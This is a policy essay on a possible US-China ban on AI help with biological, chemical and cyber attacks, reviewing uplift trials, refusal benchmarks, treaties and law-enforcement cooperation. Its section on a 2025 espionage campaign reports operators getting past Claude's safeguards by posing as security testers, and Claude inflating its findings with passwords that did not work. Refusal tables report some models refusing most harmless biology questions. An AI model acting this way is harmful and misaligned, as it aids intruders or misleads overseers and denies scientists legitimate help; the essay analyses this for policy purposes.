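The best-known test of the first kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published in 2025. It has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. Results like this probably explain why the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned in June 2026 that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions, as quoted in Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. However, SecureBio's *2025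 in Review* treats it as an open question how test scores translate into real-world risk.

Two trials with human participants, both published in 2026, help answer this question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio gave people without biology training eight sets of problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. Nearly nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

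The other trial took place in a real laboratory and had a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI or only the internet for tasks that are common in virus research. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Active Site's best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

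The trials suggest that in mid-2025 AI helped novices far more with thinking than with laboratory work. I don't find this very reassuring. So few people finished the laboratory sequence that the trial could have missed a useful effect. The laboratory trial also tested novices, but people with some training may gain the most from AI. The models it used are now more than a year old.

Some specialists think the laboratory barrier has always been lower than people assume. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can learn only by doing. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The warning is fair, but the example is a single man who succeeded, and he made explosives, not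 a virus. Researchers have also studied chemical weapons much less than biological ones, so the evidence that AI helps people make chemical weapons is weaker.

China and the United States don't need to settle how much AI helps people make biological and chemical weapons before they ban such help. A ban is urgent if the help is large or growing, and the two countries would give up little by agreeing to one even if the help is small.

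### The case for a shared ban

The argument has four premises:

1. An outbreak that began in one country would probably reach the other, so both would suffer.
2. Neither government gains if a terrorist succeeds.
3. Negotiators can describe the forbidden act without mentioning political values.
4. Both countries already belong to the treaties that outlaw these weapons, so the ban would ask for nothing new in principle.

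Covid-19 is good evidence that both countries would suffer from a biological weapon that spreads from person to person. It killed more than a million Americans, and Chinese cities were still locking down almost three years after it appeared. But a nerve gas attack in Chicago would not hurt anyone in Shanghai, so a ban on AI help with chemical weapons has to rest on a bargain in which each country restrains its models because the other does the same. Covid-19 also shows that shared suffering does not produce cooperation by itself. In 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a laboratory in Wuhan for the virus, and the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that it might have come from the United States.

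Neither government seems likely to gain from a successful terrorist attack either, at least one using a contagious disease. But the two disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that Beijing blames for attacks in Xinjiang, from one of its terrorism lists, and Beijing protested. A ban can avoid this dispute if it forbids helping anyone make these weapons, since chatbots can rarely identify their users anyway.

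#### Medicine uses the same knowledge

Helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon can be described without politics, but the description still takes judgement. Scientists who develop vaccines need much of the knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. The Biological Weapons Convention bases its ban on purpose. It forbids states to develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful uses. A government can ask a laboratory to justify the agents it keeps, but an AI model usually has only the user's question as evidence of purpose.

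Experts can nonetheless agree on much of what models should refuse. For SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand and sorted them by consensus over three rounds. They decided that models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone and answer 144 for everyone. The other 149 concern research that could be misused, and the specialists decided that models should answer these only for researchers whose identity and purpose have been checked.

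A ban could begin with the 249 or something like them. These specialists were not a delegation of Americans and Chinese, but their categories don't depend on anyone's opinion of the Communist Party or the First Amendment. The middle group would cause more trouble, because if a virologist in Wuhan asked an American company for access, somebody would have to vouch for the virologist, and the US government would be unlikely to accept the Chinese government's word.

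Bad safeguards also harm honest scientists. Ajay Agarwal, who published a one-person audit of a Chinese model in August 2026, lost access to OpenAI's service because the company flagged the audit's biology test questions as prohibited use. A government that values its biotechnology industry would want to know how often a ban would cut off honest scientists in this way.

#### A treaty without inspectors

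Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Both also voted in 2004 for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making these weapons. A ban on AI help with making them would be a specific case of that duty. I think this is the strongest of the four premises, because a government that rejected the ban would have to explain why software should be an exception.

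Membership does not prove compliance, however. The chemical treaty has an organisation with inspectors who visit declared sites. The biological treaty has neither, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. China has often called for talks on verification to resume.

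Each government suspects the other's research. The US State Department has for years raised concerns in its compliance reports about Chinese military work with possible weapons uses. Chinese officials demand explanations of American laboratories abroad and of Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. A ban aimed at private misuse would not settle these disputes, but the two governments do not need to settle them to agree on one. Even if Washington believed that Chinese military laboratories were developing banned weapons, it could still want Chinese chatbots to refuse to help terrorists.

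In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as quoted in the Foreign Policy Blogs post *At the U.N., Trump Proclaims Strong Will to Lead Global Fight* (2025). The pledge has had little visible effect on his dealings with China. It does not appear among the AI commitments that the two governments published after the September 2026 summit. That same week, Trump said that the United States would reject efforts to control AI, according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

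Even if a system of the kind Trump described worked, it would check compliance with the treaty by finding out what a state does in its own laboratories, not whether AI models give strangers help with weapons. Testers can check for such help in any model on public sale by asking the model for it, but they could not test models that a company or an army keeps to itself.

### What American and Chinese models refuse

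American officials have already tested a Chinese model in this way without needing Beijing's help. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

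CAISI graded whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the models answer, not how much their answers would help someone make a weapon. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may add to its service, while the American models had their filters switched on. This makes the test an unfair comparison of the companies but a fair comparison of what a malicious user can get, because such a user can also download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters.

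SecureBio found a similar pattern among 52 models from ten developers. The share of dangerous prompts that a model refused ranged from less than a tenth to almost all, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Over about three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became much more likely to refuse dangerous prompts without refusing more harmless ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts. Because results change this quickly, any agreement based on a single test would soon be out of date.

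A high refusal rate can also mislead. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, has 141 biological research prompts in matched sets, so that a harmless question and a risky one have the same form and differ only in the biology. It adds fifteen prompts that every model should refuse. Applied Scientific Intelligence's results page, also titled *RefusalBench*, gives each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts and a score, which is its refusal rate on the fifteen dangerous prompts minus its rate on the harmless ones. The middle column below is the sum of these two numbers, which is the refusal rate on the dangerous prompts.

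| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (US, closed) | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US, closed) | 96% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 (US, closed) | 100% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (US, closed) | 100% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (US, closed) | 10% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US, open-weight) | 93% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (US, open-weight) | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (China, open-weight) | 100% | 91% |
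| GLM-5 (China, open-weight) | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (China, open-weight) | 1% | 0% |

The results in the table do not divide neatly by country. Meta's Llama refused about as little as DeepSeek's model, and a small OpenAI model did not do much better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety in general, failed one American company (xAI), one Chinese (DeepSeek) and one European (Mistral). Even the strictest models are unreliable when they work as agents, carrying out a biological analysis over many steps. The software company LatchBio reports in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised and refused fewer than a fifth of its dangerous tasks. It calls those figures preliminary because filters blocked many requests before the models could respond.

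Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refuses 91% of harmless questions, so it hardly distinguishes them from dangerous ones, and its apparent success is weak evidence that a Chinese developer has closed the gap. An audit of its successor, Kimi K3, suggests that Moonshot's filter is the reason. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model through Moonshot's service and as downloaded weights on another company's servers. Moonshot's filter returned blank answers to 93% of the items in a multiple-choice biology test. Without the filter, the model refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and only 4% of harmless ones in a general safety test. This is a respectable result, although the test was not about weapons and Agarwal worked alone.

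Some newer Chinese models are clearly more careful than older ones, but nobody has shown that a Chinese model is as strict on biology as the best American ones when it runs outside its maker's servers. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3, then the leading Chinese model, together in July, but UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. There is no public official result for the model on biology.

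### Models that anyone can download

The hardest problem for a ban is that users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models. CAISI warns that its figures for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound because of this, and the same caveat applies to Nemotron's 93%. SecureBio estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in capability. If that is right, a terrorist whom every closed model refuses could remove the safeguards from an equally capable open-weight model about four months later.

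A promise that "our models will refuse" would therefore mean little for these models, so the governments would have to promise something about what developers do before release. Developers could, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data, as China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 already advises. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, provides some evidence that this works. They filtered such material out and then tried to teach it back to the models. The models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, and did about as well as before on other subjects. But they were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

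The alternative is to test a model before release and keep its weights private if it would help too much with making weapons. Neither government wants to give up open models, so both have reason to resist a ban. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). In the same speech, he warned about how fast AI is advancing. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts interviewed that month thought Beijing might soon tighten its rules. Chinese open models have become a political dispute in Washington, and a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends building an American alternative.

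China and the United States might still accept a narrow threshold that blocked a release only when tests showed the model would seriously help someone make a weapon. Most models would presumably pass. But a country that held back its best open model would worry that the other had not, and a single release by either would defeat the purpose of the ban. A release by a developer elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, could have the same effect. A ban between the two countries would therefore reduce and delay the danger but could not end it.

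Governments can also make it harder to get the materials for a weapon. Even someone with perfect instructions needs these materials, which can include DNA that companies make to order. If those companies had to check each order and the customer's identity, a leaked or altered model would do less harm.

### What American and Chinese experts have already signed

DNA screening is one of the most concrete items in a joint statement that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published in February 2026. NTI is an American non-profit that also works on biological risks, and CACDA is a Chinese organisation with close ties to the foreign ministry. According to NTI, the statement came out of an unofficial dialogue in Beijing in November 2025 among experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations.

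NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) has seven points. It asks countries to treat misuse of biology by non-state actors as a shared priority, to assess new risks together, including those where AI and the life sciences overlap, and to invest in "technical guardrails" for AI in biology. It calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers. It also says that nobody should ever create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Natural defences might not work against such organisms. The other points cover training younger specialists and setting common standards for overseeing risky research.

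The statement shows that specialists from the two countries can agree on wording about this subject, even on mandatory screening, which would cost companies money. A Chinese association so close to the government would probably not have signed a text that Beijing disliked, but its signature does not show that Beijing approved.

The statement covers non-state actors but not either state's own research, which is probably why both sides could sign. It calls for investment in guardrails but does not require models to refuse anything. The screening rules would follow each country's "respective domestic laws and practices", so they could differ a good deal. The statement also does not cover chemical weapons.

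### The proposal to the Security Council

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 to back a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. France had convened the meeting to discuss AI, and it took place the day before Trump and Xi held their main talks in Washington. Speaking by video, Amodei said the two main risks were misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons, and models that escape their developers' control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he gave the ban as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. He also proposed ways to evaluate models and verify commitments, and common testing standards with a system for reporting serious incidents. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) describes the narrow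 agreements as the place to start.

This order makes sense because a ban on helping people make biological weapons is the rule governments would find most embarrassing to oppose, and keeping it would require the tests and checks that harder agreements also need. Anthropic has an interest in such a ban, which would burden it less than many of its rivals because its models already refuse nearly all such requests and it does not release their weights. That interest does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the details.

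In June, Amodei had joined Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI in calling for American laws to stop people using AI to create biological weapons. Making such a weapon is already a serious federal crime, but the Democratic congressman Greg Casar thinks AI companies should also have a legal duty to prevent it. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," he wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams. China's corresponding guidance for developers is also voluntary. A ban would probably require new binding rules in both countries, and Trump has said he opposes strong regulation.

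In the published accounts of the session, neither government responded directly to the proposal. Borenstein and Peltz quote Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He was rejecting the governance structure that Amodei wanted to follow the ban, but perhaps not the ban itself. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the opposite view and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

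China's ambassador, Fu Cong, came closer to addressing the issue when he called on countries to "resolutely crack down" on misuse by the same groups that China's 2023 initiative names, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech. The report does not mention biological weapons, but his appeal would plainly cover terrorists who wanted one. Fu also encouraged open-source development, attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology, and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

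The two countries' positions on AI help with making these weapons are compatible, but China wants rules to come through the UN, which the United States will not accept. Russia, which can veto any Security Council resolution, said that each state should decide on controls for itself, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language overview of the session. A Council resolution on AI and biological weapons therefore looks unlikely soon. Trump and Xi could still agree on a sentence committing both countries to prevent AI help with biological and chemical weapons, as Biden and Xi did on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, without a new institution or a treaty.

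## Attacks on infrastructure, banks and government systems

Cyberattacks are the other use of AI that both governments clearly name as a danger, but a ban on them would be harder to agree on than a ban on help with biological weapons. Both countries have renounced biological weapons by treaty, but neither has renounced hacking, and each accuses the other of breaking into systems that its public depends on. They could probably agree to act against criminals who use AI for such attacks, but are unlikely to give up all such attacks themselves.

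In the technical sense, an attack on an institution such as a power grid, hospital, bank, court or ministry means breaking into, disabling or stealing from its computer systems. Examples include deleting a court's case files and changing the totals on a vote-counting computer. Criticism is not an attack in this sense, even if it does the institution more harm, so a chatbot that calls judges corrupt is not attacking the court. Lying to voters is also a matter of speech.

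### Crime, spying and preparation for war

Criminals usually attack for money, and many use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In November 2023 a ransomware gang attacked the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. The brokerage reportedly had to send details of its trades across Manhattan on a USB stick. The attack hurt both a Chinese state bank and an American market, so both governments had reason to want the gang stopped.

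Spies want information, so they normally leave a system running to keep collecting it. International law has no clear general ban on espionage, and both governments practise it on a large scale.

A state may also break into a rival's network and wait, so that it can cut off power or water if war comes. Specialists call this pre-positioning. It damages nothing at the time, and defenders may be unable to tell it from spying, because an intruder who can read a system's files can often change or delete them too. Defenders therefore have to guess the purpose from the target. A small water company has far less worth reading than a foreign ministry, so a state hacker who spends years in the company's network is probably preparing for sabotage.

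### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The company confirmed a few successful break-ins and spent ten days banning accounts and warning the targets.

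The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude did 80–90% of the remaining hands-on work, by Anthropic's estimate, and at its busiest made several requests a second. Typically, it worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The operators got past its safeguards by pretending to be security professionals testing their clients' defences.

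The operators relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can get, so AI helped them less by providing new techniques than by letting a few people do the work of a much larger team. Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. These mistakes limited the campaign in 2025, but they are weak evidence about what models can do now.

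Anthropic's evidence about what Claude did is stronger than its public evidence about who directed the attack. The company can see how customers use its model, but it has not explained how it identified the customers involved. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic also did not name the 30 targets. On 14 November, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking.

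Even if Anthropic is right about who was responsible, the attack was espionage. The report describes stolen data, not power cuts or cancelled operations, so a ban on damaging infrastructure would not have covered the attack.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's next disclosure caused more alarm in Washington and Beijing. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, engineers could leave it running overnight and have a complete exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) by morning.

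Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

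The Next Web, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes officials in Beijing who feared that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon and who resented that Anthropic denied China access. They had some reason to worry, because Curi and Sabin reported in 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, was using Mythos despite a government blacklist, according to a headline in the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website. Repairs to shared software such as FFmpeg also protect Chinese users who install them, but a Chinese power company could not use Mythos to check software that only Chinese power companies run.

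Mythos led a US administration that disliked regulation to consider regulating AI. In May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called the model "a gamechanger" and said officials were considering a government review of new models before release. The government later used an export-control directive to suspend all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and then eased the restrictions.

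Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that high-level concern about AI rose in both countries after Mythos appeared. The model probably made the talks more urgent but did not cause them, since prominent Chinese scholars and former officials were calling for cooperation early in 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic had heard much about it. Mythos helps explain Bessent's concern in May about non-state actors, since criminals with a similar model could attack companies that had not yet fixed their software.

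America's lead may also be brief. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this kind within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* describes a Chinese firm that already claimed to find flaws with AI on nearly the same scale. If a Chinese developer released the weights of such a model, neither government could keep it from criminals. Washington therefore has a reason to talk to Beijing about hacking, even if it distrusts everything Beijing says about China's own hackers.

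### The United Nations norm of 2015

The two governments have already accepted a norm about attacks on infrastructure. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including China, the United States and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave online. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms, and UN members endorsed them again in 2021.

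The norm does not mention AI, but it applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker uses. It covers only intentional damage from acts that already violate international law, so it adds no protection for a power station that an enemy may lawfully attack in wartime. Each state decides which of its own systems are critical. The norm is voluntary, and no court or inspector rules on whether a state has broken it.

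| Act | Does the 2015 norm cover it? |
|---|---|
| A state shuts down another country's hospitals in peacetime | Yes |
| A state disables a power station that is a lawful target in war | No |
| A state steals files from a ministry | No, because spying does not damage the service |
| A state enters a power grid's network and waits | Unclear, because it has not yet damaged anything |
| A gang locks a hospital's files for ransom | Only if a state knowingly supports the gang |

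Under a companion norm, which covers private attackers, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. This gives a government a reason to act against a gang when another country reports it, but the government can always reply that it did not know or that the evidence was poor.

China and the United States could repeat the 2015 norm in a joint statement and add the words "including with AI". They would give up almost nothing by doing so, which makes agreement more likely but also suggests the statement would achieve little. They mostly disagree about acts in the table rows where the answer is "no" or "unclear".

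### Volt Typhoon and the accusations against American agencies

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the US government believes works for the Chinese state. Microsoft described the group publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies and several allies warned that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

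China denies this. In reports published in 2024, its national computer virus centre blamed a criminal ransomware group and accused American agencies of inventing a Chinese threat to win larger budgets. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva four months earlier, a Chinese official had made remarks that the Americans present took as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous and the account came from the American side, so they add only a little to the evidence against China.

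American officials make a separate accusation about Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into telephone and internet companies, mainly to spy. In August 2025, an advisory from the United States and its allies linked the activity to three Chinese companies. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025) that China fights hacking in accordance with the law and opposes "spreading disinformation out of political agenda".

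Beijing makes similar charges. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps the country's standard time. Fortune (2025) reports the ministry's claim that the agency used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" and tried to get into a key timing system in 2023 and 2024. Banks, power companies and transport networks depend on the centre's signal, so a successful attack could cause widespread damage. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its post. Earlier, in April 2025, police in the northern city of Harbin named three people they called NSA agents and accused the agency of attacking energy, transport and water systems in the province.

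Washington has published a more detailed case about Volt Typhoon than Beijing has about the time centre, and allied governments and a private company support Washington's account. But American agencies may behave the same way. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disabling code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied. American military planners have probably looked for similar access in China.

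### Why a ban on criminal attacks is easier

Criminal attacks hurt both governments, and neither needs the criminals. Because the two economies are so closely connected, damage to one would spread. S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the Covid-19 pandemic, and MacCarthy and Schonander repeat their argument. This is speculative, but the ICBC case shows the same kind of connection on a small scale.

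Hacking is also already a crime in both countries, so they wouldn't have to settle whether it is wrong. The United States belongs to the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which China has not joined. China signed a newer UN convention against cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign it there. Having joined different treaties would complicate a formal legal agreement, but it need not stop police in the two countries from working on the same case.

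Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute told Zhu that cooperation should be limited to shared risks such as AI-enabled cybercrime and attacks by non-state actors. He wants the two governments to exchange information about threats to hospitals and power grids. Chan proposes sharing what each side learns about people who try to misuse AI models, including examples of their prompts and the groups they may belong to.

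But such information can help an attacker. Suppose Anthropic's 2025 report had led to a notice through an official channel. If the company was right about who was responsible, the hackers' employer would have learned from the notice how the company caught them. American officials could safely share the details only when they were fairly sure no Chinese agency was involved, which they rarely would be early in an investigation.

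A ban on the two states' own attacks would face a larger conflict of interest. Each government wants to spy on the other, and each may want the option of disabling the other's ports or power supply if they fight over Taiwan. A promise to give up that option would be hard to trust because the preparations are secret. Even some supporters of the AI talks see them partly as a chance to learn about the other side's weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China quoted by Chow, argued for dialogue by asking whether the United States wanted to lose the ability "to understand [their] vulnerabilities, much less how to exploit it".

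Both countries still have reasons for mutual restraint. They depend on fragile networks, and AI makes attacks faster, so a blackout that one side causes by mistake could start a war that neither wants. They could also promise not to attack hospitals without losing much military advantage, and each already has duties to protect hospitals in wartime. They would lose much more by promising never to enter each other's power grids, a subject that Obama and Xi avoided in 2015 by making a commitment that covered only the theft of business secrets.

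Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who replied to Chan, doubts that the problem of private attackers can be separated from the rivalry. He thinks efforts against them will work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using the same technologies against one another. This may be too pessimistic, because American and Chinese police have cooperated while their countries continued to spy on each other. But his warning is fair for cases in which an attacker may be both a criminal and a spy.

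### Hackers whom a state hires or ignores

In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged twelve Chinese nationals over hacking for hire. They included employees of i-Soon, a private company, and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. Prosecutors said that i-Soon billed the ministry and China's spy agency between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They also said that it sometimes hacked on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards, which would make the hacker a criminal at first and a state contractor once an agency paid.

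Washington treats some alleged state hackers as ordinary criminals. Fox News' *Kash Patel* reports that Italy arrested Xu Zewei and that he is now in American custody. In it, FBI Director Kash Patel calls Xu one of the top two cyber criminals working for China. American prosecutors say he hacked universities on the orders of Chinese state security. The United States got him from Italy because China would not have handed him over.

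Using private contractors for state hacking causes problems on the American side too. In October 2025 a former manager at a US defence contractor pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools made for the United States and its allies and selling them to a Russian broker. The broker could then sell these spying tools to another state.

A government can also tolerate criminals without hiring them. For years, Russian ransomware gangs operated with little interference as long as they attacked foreigners. In January 2022, after repeated requests from the United States, Russia arrested members of one gang, REvil. Russia had evidently been able to act against the gangs earlier but had waited until it suited its diplomacy. Cooperation collapsed in February, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

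If China and the United States banned only attacks by criminals, either could call its own contractors private criminals and claim it could not find them. Either could also accuse the other's ordinary criminals of working for the state. Qi is right that the state and non-state worlds overlap, so compliance would have to depend on what a government did after it received a credible report about hackers on its territory. A government that arrested them, or at least shut down their servers, would be complying even if nobody proved who had paid them.

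### Online fraud as a working example

Telecom and online fraud is the closest thing to a test of such cooperation. The offenders are organised gangs that work across borders and harm people in both countries, although the fraud is not technically an attack on an institution, since scammers usually persuade victims to send money rather than break into a bank. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November that cooperation against this kind of fraud had "yielded positive results" and could go further.

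The main result is an April raid in Dubai, which IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes as a joint effort by the FBI, China's Ministry of Public Security and the Dubai police, who led it. They dismantled at least nine scam centres. Dubai police arrested 275 people and Thai police arrested one more. Prosecutors in San Diego charged six people, two of whom were still fugitives. The gangs had formed false friendships and romances online, then talked their victims into fake cryptocurrency investments.

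The Chinese ministry announced the operation on 17 May, two days after Trump left Beijing, and CGTN's *China, US, UAE jointly crack down on telecom fraud in Dubai* (2026) gives the same totals of nine centres and 276 arrests. The matching totals carry some weight because the two governments' accounts of their AI talks often differ. Global Times' *“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026) relays the FBI's later claim of 300 arrests, $300 million seized and thousands of trafficked workers freed. The April announcement mentions neither the money nor the freed workers, so 276 arrests is the safer figure.

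Zhou reported in *US and China in ‘unprecedented’ cooperation against scam centres in Dubai* that Patel called the cooperation "unprecedented". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that it was an old relationship that had recovered and grown. He said the two police forces used to exchange information about drugs and illegal migration, and now also work on online fraud and crimes against children and carry out some operations together. He added that the cooperation shrinks when Washington puts more pressure on China.

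Since the raid, FBI agents and Chinese officers have also visited each other's countries to work on cases, according to The Jerusalem Post. Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026) reports that the United States handed over two suspects, one in a drugs case and one in a murder case, and that China returned a fugitive wanted for violent crimes. These exchanges are notable because the countries have no extradition treaty, as Reuters' *China’s top police chief and FBI director vow closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026) points out, but none of the three people was wanted for hacking.

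The arrests are few compared with the size of the industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) puts American losses to scams based in Southeast Asia at $10 billion or more in 2024. Each government also does much of its work without the other. China has brought home more than 20,000 fraud suspects from other countries in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, Madagascar launch first joint operation against telecom fraud* (2026). In September it set up an anti-fraud alliance with 46 founding members, and Xinhua's *China-initiated international alliance to combat telecom, cyber fraud established* (2026) names Russia but not the United States among them. A week earlier, Washington had signed an agreement with Britain to share information and run parallel investigations. The aim was to "disable" the Chinese gangs behind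 the compounds, according to the American prosecutor Jeanine Pirro, quoted in Greig's *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns* (2026).

The Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, thinks Beijing acts against scammers mainly when their victims are Chinese. In December 2025 the Chinese police published a list of 100 wanted criminals accused of scams "targeting Chinese citizens". China's highest court clarified in 2024 that defrauding foreigners is also a crime, but the Commission counts only about 40 known cases against gangs inside China for doing so. It also cites an American indictment that accuses the Prince Group, a Cambodian scam network, of bribing officials in China's police and spy ministries. But the FBI's co-deputy director, Andrew Bailey, said that agents had found no evidence that members of the Chinese government run the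 scam compounds, according to China National News' *"Chinese criminal enterprises" linked to "scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond"*.

So China's police may be tolerating some fraud against Americans while helping Americans stop other fraud. In the i-Soon case, the Justice Department charged officers of the same ministry that joined the Dubai raid. The FBI evidently decided it could work with the ministry on one kind of crime without trusting it on another. Cooperation against AI-enabled hacking could probably achieve no more than that at first.

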